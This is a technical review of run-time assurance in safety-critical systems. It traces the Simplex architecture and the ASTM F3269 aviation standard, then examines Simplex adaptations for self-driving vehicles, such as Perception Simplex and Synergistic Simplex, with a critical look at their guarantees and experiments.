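Nagarajan and colleagues begin their history of run-time assurance with the 1998 Simplex paper by Seto and colleagues and Sha's 2001 article. They equate Sha's high-assurance control subsystem with F3269's Recovery Function, and his high-performance subsystem with its Complex Function. They then trace the idea through Clark, Schierman and Hook to the first edition of the standard. Nagarajan's four co-authors include George Wilber of Boeing, who chaired the group revising the standard, and Mike Vukas of the FAA. The paper is therefore good evidence that people writing the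 second edition saw Simplex as the start of their tradition.

It is weaker evidence about the first edition, which a different working group wrote under Stephen Cook. The history is also a review of earlier research, not a record of what the drafters used. Nagarajan and colleagues do credit specific work with shaping the text on the use of several monitors, namely Schierman's report and later papers by Hook and Mark Skoog.

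*Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, a set of slides by Hook and Skoog, the latter of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, gives a different account. It starts with research in the 1980s on automatic ground collision avoidance for fighters, which led to the F-16's system. From 2012 the team adapted that system to other kinds of aircraft. Between 2015 and 2017 it added functions for small drones, including geofencing and forced landings.

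Each of these functions could try to take control of the aircraft, so the team used the Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which NASA developed in a project called Traveler, to choose between them. In EVAA, each of several simple monitors checks for one kind of danger and reports how serious the consequences would be. A component called the "moral compass" gives priority to the most serious danger. Its rules determine when to put safety before the mission and when to put human life before the aircraft.

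According to Hook and Skoog, the FAA heard of the work and responded, "Eureka, You have found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". They write that the ASTM working group was then set up to capture the EVAA concept. Their slides do not mention Simplex.

Hook and Skoog were describing their own project's influence, and their comparison of EVAA with the 2017 standard complicates the claim. They call a layout with one monitor and one switch the "traditional" framework for run-time assurance, and its components match those of F3269-17. They then list EVAA's changes, including multiple monitors, more extensive data checks and a second switch. The 2017 edition thus seems to have captured what EVAA shared with earlier run-time assurance more than what EVAA added. However, that edition used ground collision avoidance as its example, which supports NASA's account.

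The two accounts are compatible. Hook had led the 2016 autopilot paper, which drew on results from Schierman's framework, as Nagarajan and colleagues note. Schierman's team had started with Simplex, so at least one of the researchers behind EVAA knew work that descended from Simplex before the first edition appeared. That does not make EVAA a descendant of Simplex, since its ground collision work has separate roots.

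Neither Sha nor Simplex appears in the main text of F3269-21. But its list of referenced documents contains only standards and technical guidance, so the absence of a research paper there is weak evidence against a link. The best-supported conclusion is that F3269 draws on both the Simplex tradition, in which its editors placed it, and NASA's collision avoidance research.

### How far it can replace design-time assurance

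F3269 still requires design-time assurance, but it moves the burden from the Complex Function to the components that bound it. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if a failure of the Complex Function would be serious enough to demand Level A, those components must meet Level A instead. How much assurance the Complex Function itself still needs is an open question.

F3269-21 presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance or as an addition to it. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) accept it only as an addition. They argue that developers must demonstrate safety for the whole integrated system, and that work on the Complex Function provides another layer of defence against hazardous interactions. They also point out that F3269-21 itself tells designers not to use run-time assurance to make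 up for poor design of the Complex Function. In their view, the usual assurance objectives are the basis for deciding whether a design is poor.

Applied strictly, this position would make the standard much less appealing. Designers turn to F3269 because some functions cannot meet those objectives, or because the records needed to show that they do don't exist. Nagarajan and colleagues adopt a compromise from Hook's 2016 paper, in which developers receive partial credit for whatever assurance work they have done on the Complex Function. This keeps commercial and machine-learning components eligible, but regulators would still have to decide how much credit to give.

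Brat and Pai do not cite Sha, but their recommendations are in some ways closer to Simplex than F3269-21 is. They recommend that the run-time assurance scheme be simpler than the system it monitors. They also want developers to verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it, which is close to the guarantee of a Simplex recovery region. Finally, they recommend that whatever disables the main system should not also disable the monitor or the backup.

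Brat and Pai warn that run-time assurance leaves some assurance problems in machine learning unresolved, citing *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), which Pai wrote with Fenn, Nicholson and Wilkinson. After reviewing certification methods, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues similarly report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that run-time monitoring meets only some of the objectives and that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a trained model behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, and a monitor around an unexamined network does not supply it.

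Christensen and colleagues take a different approach to collision avoidance. They train a neural network to reproduce a large table of correct advice, test it on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the system consults the smaller table first. This method finds the network's errors before takeoff, but it requires a complete table of correct advice to test against.

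### Regulatory standing

In 2017, ASTM expected F3269 to become an acceptable means of showing compliance with aviation rules, but there is little public sign that it has. When the FAA accepts an ASTM standard for normal category aeroplanes, it can publish a formal notice, as it did for another standard in *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2025). There appears to be no such notice for F3269, nor any announced approval of an aircraft that relied on it. A 2024 FAA presentation on AI safety listed run-time assurance under supporting research.

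The 2021 edition also appears to be the latest. ASTM lists it as active, and ASTM's list of drone standards shows no proposed revision to it, though it shows proposed revisions to several others on the list.

Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, could give such standards a larger role. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that manufacturers would show compliance through FAA-approved industry standards and receive an "airworthiness acceptance" instead of traditional certification. F3269 would still need the FAA's approval to be used in this way. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

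## How has Simplex been adapted for self-driving vehicles?

Researchers have adapted Simplex for cars mainly by moving its check from control to perception, the software that works out what is around the vehicle. The original monitor relies on a trusted estimate of the machine's state. For a car, this includes the position of everything it might hit, and neural networks usually supply those positions. A safety controller will not brake for a parked lorry that the networks miss, even if the controller itself works perfectly.

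*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four fatal crashes involving automated driving for which investigation reports were available. In three, the system did not detect an object in the car's path: a truck, a trailer and a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored the person. These failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but they all concerned whether the system registered an obstacle.

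### A detector that engineers can analyse

Bansal's group, which includes Sha, looked for a detector simple enough to verify. Avoiding a collision takes less information than driving does, because the car has to know that something is there and how close it is, but not what it is. Underestimating the distance causes only unnecessary braking, whereas overestimating it can cause a crash, so the overestimate must have a known limit.

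They chose an existing LiDAR algorithm called Depth Clustering. LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser beams, and a typical one has a vertical stack of lasers that produces a column of points in each direction. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the ground and calculates the slope from each point to the next. It marks an obstacle if the slope changes by more than a set angle, which was 10 degrees in their tests.

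The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller to catch enough of them. The analysis reduces to a simple rule, under which the algorithm always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the LiDAR's beam angles, its height above the road and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 metres (invented values). The car is then certain to detect an obstacle 1 metre tall at any distance from the edge of the sensor's blind zone near the car up to (1 − 0.2)/0.02 = 40 metres.

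This distance sets a safe speed. A car travelling at speed v covers vL metres during a delay L, and another v²/(2a) metres while braking at a rate a. To stop within a distance D, it can go no faster than

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 metres per second squared and D = 40 metres, the limit is √(9 + 480) − 3, or about 19 metres per second (69 km/h). Below that speed, the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle of this height.

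The rule holds only if the laser beams return to the sensor, which they may not do in fog or from very reflective or transparent surfaces. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. If the example car's LiDAR normally reaches 100 metres, its safe speed falls to about 8 metres per second in haze and 1.6 in dense fog, roughly walking pace. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and a filter that discarded a real obstacle would break the guarantee.

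### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex runs this detector alongside a complete learned driving system. The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the learned system reports. If the learned system missed an obstacle that the car could hit within the time needed to stop, the safety layer brakes. It also keeps the car below the safe speed.

The safety layer brakes only for obstacles that the learned system has missed. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The safety layer brakes at first but releases the brakes once the learned system detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may avoid a worse crash with other vehicles, and the safety layer cannot judge whether it does. The drawback is that the learned planner stays in control even when it detects an obstacle and wrongly drives into it. The original Simplex monitor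 would have taken control because of where the car was heading, regardless of what the planner had detected.

The group tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset of Waymo's sensor recordings. An automatic comparison accepted the detections for 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles. This is encouraging, but the count includes the same vehicles in successive frames, so there were far fewer separate obstacles. The researchers also settled every doubtful case in the detector's favour.

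They then ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, using Baidu's Apollo as the learned driving system. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of detected objects. Below the calculated safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, Perception Simplex did as well as an ideal system that braked from the first moment. It still crashed in some runs that began too close to the obstacle for any car to stop. At 15 metres per second, for instance, a car needs 15 metres to stop at the simulated braking rate, but some runs allowed only 10.

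The speed limit looks slightly too high. The calculation assumed a worst-case computing delay of 10 milliseconds, but the measured worst cases were 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 for the fault handling that follows. With both included, the limit falls to about 17.4 metres per second. Including the wait for the next LiDAR scan would lower it further.

### Letting the two layers share information

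Perception Simplex can be too cautious. Its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake hard for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026), which Sha also co-wrote, addresses this with two links between the layers.

The first link runs from the safety layer to the learned system. If the learned system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraint that the action would violate, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requests another proposal. If the new proposal also fails the check, the safety layer brakes. The theorem for this link is that the chosen action always satisfies the safety constraints. The proof is short because every action either has passed the check or is the safety layer's own. It assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, and that the car starts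 in a set of states from which a safe action can always keep it in that set. This set is effectively a recovery region, though it isn't called one.

The published algorithm sets no deadline for the second proposal. At 19 metres per second, each tenth of a second of waiting uses up 1.9 metres of stopping distance, so the delay L would have to include the waiting time.

The second link is more contentious because it lets the safety layer use an output of the learned system. Bansal and colleagues use lane detection, so the safety layer still brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther away. They note that safety standards, including the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, normally bar unverifiable outputs of this kind from a safety layer.

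Their theorem for this link allows outputs that are "independent" of obstacle detection, meaning that neither function feeds into the other. If lane detection is correct and only obstacle detection fails, the guarantee of Perception Simplex still holds. If both fail, the risk depends on three probabilities:

- f₁ is the chance that a lane error leads directly to unsafe driving.
- f₂ is the chance that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it.
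- f₃ is the chance that a lane error corrupts the safety layer.

| Design | Risk when lane and obstacle detection both fail | If f₁ = f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.75 |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.5 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.625 |

A further theorem bars the safety layer from using "upstream" outputs, which feed into the learned obstacle detector. Suppose a program that cleans up sensor data for the detector erases an obstacle. The detector will miss it, and a safety layer using the same cleaned data could miss it too, leaving nothing to catch the error. Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because these would create a loop that their model cannot analyse.

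### Are lane and obstacle detection really independent?

The definition of independence excludes a path from one function to the other but allows a common cause. In the group's tests, a single neural network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare on the camera could spoil both. The safety layer can therefore receive through the lane link the same kind of upstream fault that the other theorem bars it from receiving directly.

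This leaves the theorem true, because the theorem applies only when lane detection is right. But it can make the unprotected case much more common. Suppose each function fails in one scene in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one scene in a million. If a tenth of the obstacle failures have a cause that also spoils lane detection, both fail in about one scene in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

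If the network misses a stalled car in the vehicle's own lane and also misplaces the lane boundary, the safety layer may treat the car as being in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex might then only release the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues' formulas show a higher risk when object detection and lane detection both fail. They therefore go too far in writing that faulty lane detection adds no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex.

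They defend the assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, since every Simplex car has to assume its brakes work. They also argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. The second point is fair, but the comparison with brakes is weaker because engineers can use design-time assurance to show that brakes are fit for their role, while the lane detector is part of the learned system that Simplex is meant to guard against.

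### What the experiments found

The group tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each of two scenarios. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned system's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system crashed in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex and the version with the lane link stopped safely every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex completed the route only once in ten runs, because a run ended whenever emergency braking stopped the car. The version with the lane link completed it seven times. Its successful runs took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone.

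TransFuser++ could not accept constraints from the safety layer, so the group tested the other link in a different simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs (74 percent) by changing lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. These results show that each link can reduce needless stopping, but no experiment combined the two links in one vehicle.

The CARLA tests had no other traffic, and the guarantees assume stationary obstacles, working sensors and, for the lane link, correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, so they apply it to motorways with separated carriageways. Even there, another car can cut in closer than the stopping distance. The lane link makes cut-ins harder to handle because it weakens the safety layer's response to vehicles in the next lane.

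### A rover and a missed checkpoint

Simulations do not show whether a fault in the learned software could disable the safety layer on a real computer. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small rover to address this problem. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, separated the neural network, camera and internet connection from the monitor, LiDAR and motor controls. The monitor lowered the speed limit as the rover approached an obstacle and finally ordered a stop. A person then had to approve any restart.

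When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without crashing.

Nesti and colleagues credit Simplex, but they set the rover's safety distances by experiment rather than computing a recovery region. They also kept the side distances small to avoid constant stops in a corridor two metres wide, reasoning that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second. Part of the safety argument therefore depends on the untrusted controller, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit.

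A self-driving vehicle must complete its trip as well as avoid collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe at the time but make the trip fail, such as a route that skips a required checkpoint. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects commands that would endanger the vehicle or make the mission impossible. In 108 simulated trips with such faults, the monitor raised the success rate from 0.44 to 0.73. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults and left the rate at 0.44, but Simplex was never meant to check whether a vehicle would complete its route.

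### What companies and standards say

Researchers still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes it as the run-time layer for machines that use large AI models. Such a model could propose actions, but it would have authority over the machine only while a monitor's conditions hold. One of the paper's 14 authors works at TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops self-driving software, but the agenda is not evidence of what the company puts in its vehicles.

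Waymo and NVIDIA describe designs with a similar division. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies its learned driving model's trajectories. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes an AI driving model, Alpamayo, paired with independent safety checks. According to Turing Post, NVIDIA's Ali Kani describes the arrangement as two parallel stacks, a learned stack and a classical one that provides redundancy and explicit guardrails.

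Waymo's validation layer resembles the Simplex monitor, and NVIDIA's classical stack could serve as a safety controller. But a Simplex system also needs proof that its safety controller can recover the vehicle, and a monitor that switches to that controller while recovery is still possible. The companies' descriptions do not show that their systems meet either requirement. Because the descriptions do not credit Simplex, they also do not show that it influenced vehicles now on the road. Engineers could have adopted a separate checker from general safety practice.

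Road-vehicle standards give developers reasons to consider such a design. NVIDIA's safety report explains that ISO 26262 deals with system failures, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. A neural network that misses a pedestrian on healthy hardware is an example of the hazards ISO 21448 covers.

Adding a checker does not by itself satisfy ISO 26262, which grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), the counterpart of aviation's design assurance level. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that a Simplex-style split does not assign an ASIL or prove that the two channels are independent. Developers must still examine everything the channels share, including sensors, power, processors and memory. In Perception Simplex, for example, a single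 LiDAR fault could blind the safety layer and impair the learned system.

### Why stopping is not always safe

The Simplex guarantee requires a machine to remain safe after its safety controller takes over. A car's safety controller usually slows the car down or stops it, which seems easier than keeping an aircraft flying, but a car stopped in a live traffic lane is safe only if other drivers avoid it.

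Hard braking can cause a crash. Suppose the example car brakes from 19 metres per second, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later. The following car covers an extra 28.5 metres before it starts to slow down, so it will hit the first car if the gap is any smaller. The speed limit in Perception Simplex doesn't account for this danger because it is based only on the obstacle ahead. A false alarm could cause a collision even when the road ahead is clear.

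Tsai and Hariri's results also point to the weakness of a simple fallback. Their safety controller kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. This fallback activated in all 30 trips that still failed under their monitor, but it did not prevent the failures. Of these trips, 24 involved a failure of driving safety and 21 took place in dense traffic. Detecting a problem therefore did not guarantee a safe recovery, although the figures do not show that slowing down caused the failures, because the categories overlap.

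NVIDIA says a highly automated vehicle must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition". On a motorway, that might mean driving to the hard shoulder before stopping. The safety controller would then have to find the lane edge, judge gaps in moving traffic and steer through them. These tasks need much of the perception that engineers cannot yet verify, and a controller that could do them would lose much of the simplicity that Simplex relies on.
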